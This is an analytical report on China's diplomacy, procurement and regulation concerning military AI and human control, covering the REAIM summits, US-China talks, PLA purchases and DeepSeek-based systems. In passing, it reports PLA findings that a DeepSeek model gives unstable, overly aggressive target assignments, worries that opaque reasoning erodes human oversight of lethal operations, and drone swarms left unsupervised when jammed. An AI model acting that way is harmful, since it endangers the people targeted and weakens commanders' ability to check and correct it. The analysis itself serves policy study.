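In their CCW papers, Chinese officials have named particular dangers, including indiscriminate killing and machines that develop beyond what humans expect, and their account of these dangers has stayed roughly the same since 2018. The papers could not show whether officials disagreed, because governments, including those of the United States and Russia, write such texts to present a single position.

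China's 2022 and 2025 CCW papers carry only the country's name, not that of the agency that wrote them. The Foreign Ministry publishes China's statements on the subject, and its Department of Arms Control represents the country in related talks. For example, the department's director-general, Sun Xiaobo, spoke for China at the 2026 review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (Sun, 2026). The department is therefore the most likely author of the CCW papers, but the PLA's role is not public. PLA officers may write the military passages, approve the finished text or see it only afterwards.

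The language of China's 2022 paper suggests that its drafters drew on military thinking. The paper divides an attack into "observation, orientation, decision, action", a sequence that comes from American air force theory and is familiar to PLA writers. It also defends autonomy as a way to help weapons survive on the battlefield. A diplomat could have taken these ideas from published work, so they don't show that officers took part in the drafting.

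The most likely sign of an internal dispute came in the second week of April 2018, when China announced that it wanted a binding protocol just after submitting a paper that did not call for one. The Foreign Ministry and the army may have disagreed, and the delegation may have received new instructions at short notice. Or China may have planned both steps, submitting a cautious paper for the record and making the announcement to attract press coverage, as Kania's theory of deliberate ambiguity would suggest. The public record fits either explanation.

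Kania also warned that there might be "daylight" between the diplomats and the army. This is a serious possibility because the PLA answers to no ministry. A promise the Foreign Ministry makes in Geneva affects weapon design only if the Central Military Commission chooses to enforce it.

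## Agreements on military AI that China has joined or refused

Since 2023, Xi Jinping and his diplomats have had several chances to accept or refuse commitments on military AI. These choices are better evidence than speeches, because critics can cite a text against a government that endorsed it, and a government that refuses a widely supported text looks evasive. The consequences are still modest, because none of the texts is legally binding or lets one country inspect another's weapons. A commitment Xi makes himself is more likely to influence the PLA than a paper the Foreign Ministry submits in Geneva, because he chairs the Central Military Commission.

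### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI with a meeting in The Hague in February 2023. More than 60 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed its Call to Action. They agreed to use military AI in line with international law, to keep people responsible and accountable for decisions, and to encourage one another to write national policies. The text did not restrict any weapon. China's representative, Tan Jian, told the summit that countries should not use AI to pursue military dominance and should work through the United Nations.

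At the same summit, the United States launched its own political declaration with more practical demands, such as that armies test their systems rigorously and be able to switch off any that behave unexpectedly. Dozens of countries later endorsed the declaration, but China did not.

China sent a delegation to the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, but did not endorse its Blueprint for Action. Around 60 of the governments there endorsed it, including the United States, and about 30 did not. The Blueprint was more specific than the Call to Action. It covered risk assessments and confidence-building measures, and it called for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, said afterwards that the delegation had presented China's own principles for governing AI and that China would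 remain open and constructive, but she did not name a passage that China objected to.

China probably refused to sign the Blueprint because someone in Beijing found a commitment in it that the government did not want others to hold it to. The same two countries had run the summit in The Hague, where China signed, so dislike of the organisers is not enough to explain the refusal. The biggest change between the summits was in the text. The PLA is an obvious candidate for having raised the objection, but no public record shows who did.

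China's refusal to sign the Blueprint counts against the view that Beijing will sign anything that makes it look responsible, because signing would have brought good publicity and committed it to little. The refusal counts equally against the view that Beijing wants whatever limits it can get.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and supported clear chains of command, testing and training. They also agreed to share information about national oversight where security allowed. China declined again, and this time so did the United States. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.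 Some delegates also blamed strained relations between Washington and its European allies for the low number of signatures.

China went from signing to refusing between the first and second summits, and the United States did the same between the second and third. China's refusal at A Coruña isn't evidence that it is unusually unwilling to accept limits, because the United States, its main rival, also refused to sign the same text.

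### The Defence Ministry's criticism of Washington

About a month after A Coruña, the Defence Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin made his remarks about algorithms deciding who lives and dies. The title of the ministry's statement called for people to lead military uses of AI and prevent loss of control.

The principle Jiang defended was close to the one China had just declined to sign in Spain. China may have objected to the forum or to other parts of the declaration, so its refusal does not prove that Jiang was insincere. But a defence ministry gives up nothing by criticising an adversary, and his words would be more convincing if the PLA had published a rule on which decisions its own algorithms may take. The Pentagon has had a public directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, whereas Metcalf found no public PLA policy on the ethics of military AI ten years later.

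China's defence minister, Dong Jun, was more conciliatory in September 2026. CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026) reports that he called for more dialogue at the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing that drew delegates from nearly 100 countries. Dong's office handles the army's foreign relations, but the Central Military Commission has the power to restrict a weapon, and Dong was not one of the two members left on the commission after the January purge.

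### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Xi accepted a more important commitment when he met President Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to a White House statement quoted in *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide on nuclear weapon*, they agreed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

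The United States and China took a long time to agree on this one sentence. The United States, Britain and France made a broader commitment in 2022. Before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, the press reported that they might announce a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons, but they agreed only to hold talks about AI. In May 2024, an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western commitment. That July, China suspended arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. According to GZERO Media's *china says no to ai powered nukes*, the leaders reached the agreement in a 90-minute meeting after months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks.

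The Lima statement covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not the information a leader would base that decision on. Suppose satellites detect heat from possible missile launches. Software determines whether the signal is an attack, estimates where the missiles will land, and recommends a response. A leader then gives the order. This process satisfies the statement even if every step before the order is automatic and no one has time to check any of them.

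The Seoul Blueprint would have covered more of these steps, because it extended human control to actions critical to "informing" the decision as well as carrying it out. China refused that wording in September and accepted the narrower sentence two months later. The most natural explanation is that Beijing was willing to rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but wanted to remain free to use AI in early warning and planning. It may also have preferred a bilateral agreement with Washington, which treated the two countries as equals, to a text that American allies had organised.

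The statement also does not define human control or provide a way to check it. It does not cover conventional attacks on nuclear forces, although Chinese defence researchers fear that AI could make such attacks effective enough to undermine deterrence.

Xi gave up very little by agreeing. A leader who insists on personal command of the armed forces has no reason to let software start a nuclear war, whether or not he worries about AI in general. Beijing's months of resistance are more informative than its eventual agreement. If it had seen the statement only as an easy way to get good publicity, it could have agreed earlier. It may have taken the commitment seriously enough to study it, or it may have withheld consent as leverage in other ongoing disputes.

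GZERO Media reports that a US national security memorandum in October 2024 explicitly barred the use of AI to bypass existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons. China has published no equivalent order.

The main Chinese accounts of the autumn 2026 summits do not repeat the Lima sentence. The list of results from Xi's September visit to Washington mentions nuclear weapons only in connection with Iran, and the account of the November meeting in Shenzhen does not mention them. Neither government is known to have withdrawn the statement. But it dates from the last weeks of Biden's presidency, and a public reaffirmation by Xi and Trump would have shown that it still applied.

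### AI in China's nuclear command

The Lima statement leaves open the use of AI in early warning, which is becoming more important to China. For decades China kept most of its nuclear warheads apart from their missiles and planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, so its leaders would have had hours or days to find out what had happened. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a shift towards "early warning counterstrike", in which China would launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrived.

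An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and a submarine-launched missile can take less. Detecting the launch, confirming it and sending orders take up much of that time. AI could speed up the confirmation and give leaders more time to think. But the Chinese authors' worries about opaque models and false alarms concern this part of the process, which the Lima sentence does not cover.

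The Lima statement matches the consensus among Chinese experts that people should make the final decision, so Beijing probably did not have to overrule its own specialists to agree to it. It is unknown whether China's commanders apply the same caution to warning systems.

### Who attended the talks between the two governments

China and the United States have also discussed AI directly, first in Geneva under Biden and then, two years later, under Trump.

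| Meeting | Chinese side | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Foreign Ministry officials, with others from civilian agencies | Exchange of views, no agreement |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Xi | Agreement to hold a government dialogue |
| Trade talks in the United States, September 2026 | Vice-Premier He Lifeng's economic team | First AI dialogue under Trump |
| Washington, September 2026 | Xi | A continuing dialogue and an incident channel |
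| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi, with senior party, diplomatic and economic officials | By the American account, human involvement in military decisions |

In Geneva, a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese delegation, which also included people from the science ministry, the internet regulator and other civilian bodies. McGuire's complaint that Beijing sent diplomats is therefore only partly accurate. China did not publicly list a military office among its participants. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology.

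The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Foreign Ministry as saying that the leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither side's official account explicitly mentioned the wider competition over technology. Specialists consulted for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the new channels were.

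The first talks took place in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, when Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) describes their discussions as preparation for the summit. China's commerce ministry placed the AI dialogue under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so officials who mainly dealt with tariffs were also responsible for discussing dangerous AI.

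*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results of the state visit. The seventh item includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. In a separate paragraph after the eight items, the ministry says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The ministry thus treats AI incidents and military crises as separate subjects, although an incident involving an AI weapon would be both.

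The United States proposed the incident channel, and *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that the proposal covered significant incidents and greater transparency. China agreed to the channel, but the published result contains no promise of transparency. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

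The new AI channel could fail if one side declines to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic.

### What the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The evidence for the broadest commitment is one American official's account. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

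If Xi agreed to this, he went further than in Lima, because the commitment would also cover conventional war. But Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" actions and operations. The PLA could accept the second version without changing any of its plans, because a general's order to begin an offensive would count as human involvement in a major operation, even if drones then chose every target.

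The Chinese account was less specific. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua's Chinese-language report gives the same message and adds that Trump proposed more cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Neither version mentions military decisions. The Chinese-language report says Xi was accompanied by Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng, Huang Kunming "and others". None of the four named officials is a soldier.

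An American account had also gone further than the Chinese one two months earlier, in September, when the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology super intelligence. China's Foreign Ministry kept calling it AI, and in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) a spokesperson said only that Beijing respected the American choice. That disagreement was trivial, but it is a reason to wait for Chinese confirmation before counting Bessent's claim as a commitment by Xi.

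On 10 November, Bessent had set out larger aims for the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The accounts from Shenzhen mention no agreed testing method and no procedure for the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

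### Diplomatic gain or shared danger

This record could mean that Beijing uses talk of safety to gain status and influence, or that it wants limits on dangers that also threaten China.

The argument that China joins agreements for diplomatic gain is strongest where joining required little of it. China signed the vaguest of the three summit texts and refused the more detailed ones. It also accepted a nuclear commitment that ruled out something its leader was unlikely to want. Talks also raise China's standing. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared losing the AI race. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July.

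American policy makes this kind of gain easy. When Washington is certain to refuse binding rules, Beijing can call for cooperation with little risk that anyone will accept. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews reported the contrast under the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

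Some facts fit better with a real interest in shared limits. China accepted Washington's proposal for the incident channel, although using it to report a runaway Chinese model would reveal a Chinese failure to a rival. China also kept talking when it received little in return. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. In 2024, Beijing had suspended arms control talks over a dispute about Taiwan. Its willingness to keep talking in 2026 is hard to explain if it wanted safety talks mainly to win relief from chip controls, though it may have hoped for later concessions or valued the wider trade truce.

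The two motives can also coexist. American officials have mixed aims too. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Seeking that insight is compatible with sincere concern about AI accidents.

On balance, the evidence supports a limited version of the shared-danger reading. Beijing seems willing to accept commitments to prevent outcomes it would also regard as disastrous, such as an unauthorised nuclear launch, as long as they leave the PLA free to develop its weapons. The absence of military officials from the AI talks fits this pattern, since civilians can discuss laboratory accidents without involving the PLA's programmes. The memorandum on crisis communication would be a better test, because the PLA itself would have to sign it and later decide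 whether to answer calls during a crisis.

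## What procurement records and fielded systems show

Purchases are a stricter test of the PLA's position on human control than its statements, because an army that wants a safety feature has to order it and pay for it. The PLA posts many of its orders online, and foreign researchers have collected thousands that involve AI. The researchers have mostly studied which capabilities the PLA wants, and much less whether it also orders tests, explanations or a way to switch a system off.

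### How researchers use the purchase requests

The PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Only a small number concern AI. A request describes what a unit wants, sometimes in great detail, and often sets a deadline. A later notice names the winner and usually gives the price.

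For its February 2026 study of the PLA's AI "wish list", CSET gathered more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024. Nearly all were procurement announcements, early notices of an intention to buy, requests for price quotations or open tenders. The researchers, Emelia Probasco, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul, used keywords and a language model to find the requests, and the model also translated them. They then read a large subset and checked the translations against the original Chinese. Their definition of "AI-related" is broad and includes data collection and computer hardware, so the total is not a count of AI weapons. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), which they published in Foreign Affairs the following month, presents their findings and draws on three years of requests.

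The collection has gaps where the risks are greatest, because it contains no classified documents and CSET found no requests for major weapons systems. CSET also leaves robots and autonomous vehicles for later publications unless a request ties them to a task such as reconnaissance. It doesn't count requests by purpose, because many are vague or serve several purposes. The requests are no longer online, and CSET withholds references to individual documents because they are sensitive, so readers can't easily check the quotations.

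A request also doesn't show that anyone delivered a working system. Award notices are better evidence, but the sums are small. Of the 2,857 notices that McFaul and colleagues collected, 2,090 gave a value, totaling $535.5 million, or about $256,000 on average. An award of that size would pay for a trial or some software, but not for a fleet of autonomous aircraft.

### What the PLA asks for

Many of the requests are for help in finding targets. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and the timing, striking, and assessing the damage. Most of the targeting requests CSET found concern the first three steps, and a few concern damage assessment. Units wanted software to recognise camouflaged people, pick out submarines from sonar data and help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter.

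This suggests that the PLA mainly uses public tenders to buy machines that find targets rather than ones that decide to attack them. However, the PLA is most likely to keep the later steps secret or develop them inside a larger weapons programme. Errors in finding targets can also kill people. If software labels a bus as a troop carrier, the officer who approves the strike may see only the label.

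Other requests are for decision-support systems, which gather information and suggest what to do. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software that reads news and social media to predict political tension and unrest. *China's AI Arsenal* warns that an enemy could deceive such software by flooding social media with false signals, which could lead to unintended escalation. The Chinese defence researchers who worried about false warnings wrote mostly about sensors, but a system that misreads the news could mislead a leader in the same way.

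Many of the requests allow only three to six months for the work. CSET takes this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting widely and wants to learn quickly what works. Such deadlines leave little time for testing before delivery, but small trials of prototypes may reveal faults before the PLA buys a system in large numbers. The danger depends on what happens between the trial and regular service, a stage that procurement notices don't cover.

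### Safety requirements that nobody has counted

None of these studies sorted the requests by whether they require testing, explainable results, human approval or a safe response to a fault, and no other published study appears to have done so.

In the examples CSET quotes, one PLA unit wanted face-recognition cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in ten million. Another ordered three benchmark datasets along with its deepfake-detection software, which would let it measure how well the software worked. A third wanted displays of network traffic that would help human operators spot anomalies and make better decisions. McFaul and colleagues list test and evaluation technologies among the goods in their award notices. The PLA therefore at least sometimes specifies error rates and pays for testing. None of the examples CSET quotes includes an off switch, but CSET chose them to illustrate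 capabilities, so this is not evidence that the PLA doesn't ask for one.

A study designed to answer the question could work as follows:

1. Draw 400 requests at random from those for systems that recommend or take an action, such as targeting software, drone control and cyber tools. Leave out cameras and servers.
2. Have two readers of Chinese code each request separately. They would record whether it requires tests before acceptance, an explanation of the system's outputs, human approval before a named action, and a safe response if the system fails or loses its link.
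3. Separate requirements that a supplier could fail from stock phrases. "*Anquan* and reliable", for example, would not count.
4. Do the same for American requests for similar systems.

If 10 per cent of the Chinese sample required human approval, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, which is precise enough to show whether such requirements are routine or rare.

A request that doesn't mention human approval might still rely on a general military standard or a classified annex, so omissions would need careful interpretation. Comparison with the American sample would help, because it would have the same problem, and so would comparison within the Chinese sample. If requests for targeting software mentioned human approval no more often than requests for translation software, the principle in the PLA Daily would probably not be reaching the people who write the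 requests.

Researchers could try out the coding on CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, a public set of 343 contract notices from April to November 2020. It would not be enough for the full study because it predates current language models and award notices contain less technical detail than requests.

### Drone swarms and self-driving vehicles

On 25 March 2026, Chinese state television showed a complete operation by Atlas, a drone swarm system made up of a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports how an institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group thinks armies should judge such systems. The institute warned against being impressed by hundreds of drones flying together and listed five abilities that help a swarm win in battle, including survivability,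 situational awareness, and planning and decision-making.

The command vehicle implies that people direct Atlas, but it does not show how closely. They might approve each target or only assign the swarm an area and a mission. The institute describes swarms as driven by "collective emergence", meaning that the group's behaviour arises from the drones' responses to one another and not from central instructions. Some Chinese defence researchers have pointed out that such behaviour is hard to predict from tests on a single drone.

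In an investigation reprinted by the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters searched hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records for similar systems. About two dozen of the tenders and patents were for drones that recognise and track targets and fly in formation "with little human intervention". That phrase describes how the drones fly and search, but does not specify who authorises an attack. Reuters could not establish that manufacturers had built all of the products.

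The human role may also change during a battle. CSET suggested in October 2021 that the PLA might compensate for its weak networks by putting AI on the weapons themselves, so that they could operate partly or fully on their own. If an enemy jammed the radio link, a swarm of these weapons would have no human supervisor. China's 2022 paper on autonomous weapons does not resolve this case.

Ground vehicles raise less concern about machines choosing whom to kill. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that uses DeepSeek's AI and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. That doesn't mean it can choose targets. In November 2024 the PLA also invited bids for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, which could spare soldiers a dangerous job. But the Taipei Times also reports that state media have shown armed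 robot dogs in military drills, and it isn't clear from the pictures who decides when they fire.

### Military uses of Llama and DeepSeek

Language models have a more limited role in most of the known cases. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes ChatBIT, which researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science built from an early version of Llama, a freely available model from the American company Meta. ChatBIT answers questions about military subjects and helps analyse public information. Meta's licence forbids military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it.

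ChatBIT scored higher than another model of the same size when the researchers measured how closely each model's wording matched reference answers. But these scores don't show whether a model indicates when it lacks the information to answer, which matters more to an intelligence officer than fluent wording. A person reads ChatBIT's answers and decides what to do with them. OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reports that the researchers did not say whether the PLA had put ChatBIT into service.

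Cheung argues that China's adoption of AI in such projects shows it has no real interest in reducing the risks. In September 2024 He Lei, a retired deputy head of the same academy, called for the United Nations to restrict AI in warfare. Cheung's conclusion doesn't follow, because a government can want a chatbot for its analysts and also want limits on autonomous weapons, just as it can buy missiles and support a ban on nerve gas. A PLA programme that broke the limits He proposed would be much better evidence of insincerity.

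Another project leaves more decisions to software. Engineers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 in a simulation to choose how to jam an enemy's radar, while a second program adjusted the tactics from moment to moment. Combining the two programs raised the simulation's score for successful jamming by 25 to 31 per cent. No person approved each step, but this was a simulation, and jamming doesn't kill anyone directly.

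Since early 2025, DeepSeek's models have become the PLA's most visible choice. Jamestown Foundation found dozens of procurement documents over six months requesting tools based on them. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) lists examples including translation and document writing, propaganda, and a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025, about two months after DeepSeek released its best-known model, a unit in Anhui province requested a cyber training range that used DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". A training range is a fairly safe place to discover a model's faults. The command system for unmanned vehicles is more worrying, and its operator's role is unknown.

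Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours for the same task. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison is odd, because 48 hours would give the planners only about 17 seconds per scenario. If the system does work at that speed, no commander can check its reasoning, so the commander will have little basis for accepting or rejecting the result.

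### Faults that PLA researchers found in DeepSeek

Some PLA researchers have described specific problems of this kind. According to the Jamestown Foundation's summary of a June 2025 article from the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy and related research, DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, is too large to run on small unmanned vehicles. The more compact V3 suits them better but reasons less deeply and sometimes produces unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. In their evaluations, defence research institutes also reported varying delays, results that were hard to reproduce on a strained network, and test samples too small to support firm conclusions.

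This is better evidence of safety deliberation than most articles from before 2023, because the authors name a model the PLA is buying and something dangerous it does. Assigning targets too aggressively is a safety fault in the ordinary sense, whatever the authors' motive for reporting it.

Specialists differ mainly in emphasis on the military use of DeepSeek. Engineers at a leading aircraft design institute and researchers at the National University of Defense Technology support wider use, but say that the PLA must verify the model's advantages itself and that people must keep authority over it. Others worry that opaque reasoning could erode human oversight of lethal operations, or that an enemy could manipulate a model whose code is partly public.

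Supporters propose distributed verification of the models, watermarks that make them traceable, and stronger login checks. These safeguards would mostly protect DeepSeek against tampering and theft. They would do little about an untampered model that recommends too many targets to an authorised officer. No public record shows that the PLA delayed or cancelled a DeepSeek project because of such faults.

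### Whether AI is meant to replace weak officers

The PLA's reasons for wanting decision-support systems affect how much human control will remain in practice. In *China's AI Arsenal*, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argue that China's leaders do not trust the military's chain of command and fear that it would be overwhelmed in a fast-moving war. They write that the PLA "may be tempted" to use AI as an alternative to a weak and inexperienced officer corps. If so, the leadership would be relying on officers whose judgement it doubts to supervise the AI.

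The procurement records support only part of this thesis. They show that the PLA wants the systems, but none of the requests the three researchers quote gives distrust of officers as the reason. The claim about that motive comes from other research on the PLA. The United States, Israel and Ukraine have also built decision-support systems, as CSET notes. An army with excellent officers would still want help with the volume of data from modern sensors, so the purchases alone hardly make the thesis more likely.

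Because the PLA Daily's line is that commanders decide, Lim concludes that the leadership must be imposing any such substitution against the army's stated position. He takes this as a reason to doubt that it will succeed. But an army's public position is a weak obstacle when the party leader has already removed most of the high command. The newspaper's line and the purchases also conflict less than Lim suggests. The line requires a commander to give the order and bear responsibility for it, but not to have done the thinking behind it. A nervous colonel who approves every recommendation from the machine would comply with it, even if the leader's aim was to replace the colonel's judgement with the machine's.

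Evidence from inside units could show whether this is happening, but no outsider has published any. It could show, for example, whether an officer who rejects the machine's advice has to explain why, and whether headquarters receives the same advice and can see that the officer ignored it. In an army afraid of purges, either practice would discourage officers from disagreeing with the machine.

Some PLA writers favour a different solution to the same weakness. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that PLA Daily writers consider drone warfare too fast for China's chain of command and cite Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system. American analysts doubt that the party will let officers in the field decide for themselves. If the analysts are right, the pressure to automate will grow, because officers would not be free to act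 quickly and headquarters would be unable to keep up.

The thesis is therefore plausible but unproven. It describes a temptation to replace commanders' judgement with software and does not show that China has done so.

### How each country reviews new weapons

Before an army fields a new weapon, it can check whether the weapon is lawful and whether it works as intended. China joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1983. Article 36 of the protocol requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. The United States has never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

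In January 2023, the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its public policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which *China's AI Arsenal* still described as an American requirement in March 2026.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty to review weapons | National policy | Article 36 |
| Published military rule on the human role | Directive 3000.09 | None known |
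| Approval of autonomous weapons | Senior officials, before development and again before fielding | Not public |
| Exceptions | Some defensive and non-lethal systems; a waiver for urgent military need | Not public |
| Testing | Realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts | Only an outline of the general rules is public |

The directive is less strict than people often suppose. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike, and its term "appropriate" is about as vague as "necessary", the term China's 2022 paper uses for human-machine interaction. Its main advantage is that it names the officials who must approve a weapon, so Congress and journalists can ask whether they did. But publication doesn't guarantee a thorough review. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has told the Pentagon to take a "wartime approach to blockers" that delay military AI,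 and officials may treat a careful review as a blocker.

China may have a review procedure even though it has said nothing about one. Article 36 doesn't require countries to publish their reviews or explain how they conduct them, and many parties to the protocol have disclosed nothing. The PLA would probably say nothing whether or not it reviewed its weapons. But a rival army can't rely on a review that is kept secret, even if the review stops a dangerous weapon.

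There is better evidence that the PLA tests equipment in general. In February 2022 the Central Military Commission introduced new testing regulations, and state media reported that equipment would go through performance tests, operational tests and assessment in service. The full text is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the regulations set separate standards for systems that learn or act autonomously. The regulations may have been partly a response to the complaints about testing standards that Bresnick found in Chinese journals, but the small samples in the DeepSeek tests suggest that the problem remained in 2025.

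The PLA does punish suppliers who break its rules. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the PLA banned Shanxi 100 Trust, a 266-person company, from military procurement for a year for submitting false bidding materials. The company had won one of the largest contracts for DeepSeek-related tools. The ban shows that a procurement office can exclude even an important AI supplier, although the offence was dishonesty, not supplying an unsafe product. The case also casts doubt on the PLA's test results, because such falsification is common in its procurement and a company willing to fake a bid may also fake a test result.

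## Domestic AI rules and how they are made

Some companies that supply the PLA also offer AI to the public. Civilian regulators, who have been making binding AI rules since 2022, oversee that part of their business. A company that breaks these rules can lose the right to run its service, so the rules are a good place to look for evidence of restraint. Their relevance to the claim about China depends on which dangers they cover and whether they apply to military work.

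### What the binding rules require

| Rule and date of effect | What a developer must do | Who checks | Main harm targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, March 2022 | Tell users how recommendations work and let them switch off personal ones; register influential algorithms | CAC, with the industry, police and market regulators | Forbidden content, addiction, unfair treatment of customers and workers |
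| Synthetic media, January 2023 | Label realistic fakes, verify users' identities, and prompt users to get consent before altering a person's face or voice | CAC, with the industry and police ministries | Disinformation and fraud |
| Generative AI, August 2023 | Use lawful training data, prevent forbidden output, and pass a security assessment if the service is influential | CAC, with six other bodies | Forbidden content, discrimination, misuse of personal data |
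| Revised Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Nothing new | No new body | AI risks in general |
| Companion services, July 2026 | Help users in danger, offer modes for different ages, and keep virtual partners away from minors | CAC, with four other agencies | Self-harm and harm to children |
| Technology exports, October 2026 | Register certain transfers abroad; the government has also proposed controls on 23 AI technologies | Commerce and science ministries | Misuse abroad and loss of technology to rivals |

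The rules on recommendation algorithms cover much more than politics. Apps may not use recommendation algorithms designed to addict users. Delivery platforms must protect couriers' pay, hours and rest when software assigns their orders, and online shops may not use data on a customer's habits to charge unreasonable prices.

The strictest checks apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", a phrase that appears in the 2022 rules and in both sets of rules from 2023. In practice this covers most popular chatbots. The test is how far a service can influence crowds rather than what its model can do, so a model that helps a few hundred chemists design molecules could be more dangerous than a video app with millions of users and still escape the check. The European Union's AI Act instead presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its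 training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations.

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, for the first time since the law took effect in 2017. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring. The newsletter AI Safety in China notes that the article is in a chapter on support and promotion and gives developers no new obligations.

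### The generative AI rules from draft to final text

The CAC published its draft generative AI rules on 11 April 2023 and took comments for a month. In July it issued the final text jointly with six other bodies, and most of the changes favoured the companies.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services for the public, with no exemption for research | Exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public |
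| Truth | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve it |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop the output and correct the model, with no deadline |
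| Security assessment | Every service for the public | Services that can influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' identities | Providers must verify them | No such clause |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None of its own; existing laws apply |

The objectors won almost everything except on political content, which mattered most to the party. The rules kept the ban on output that undermines the party's rule or the socialist system, and the duty to uphold "core socialist values".

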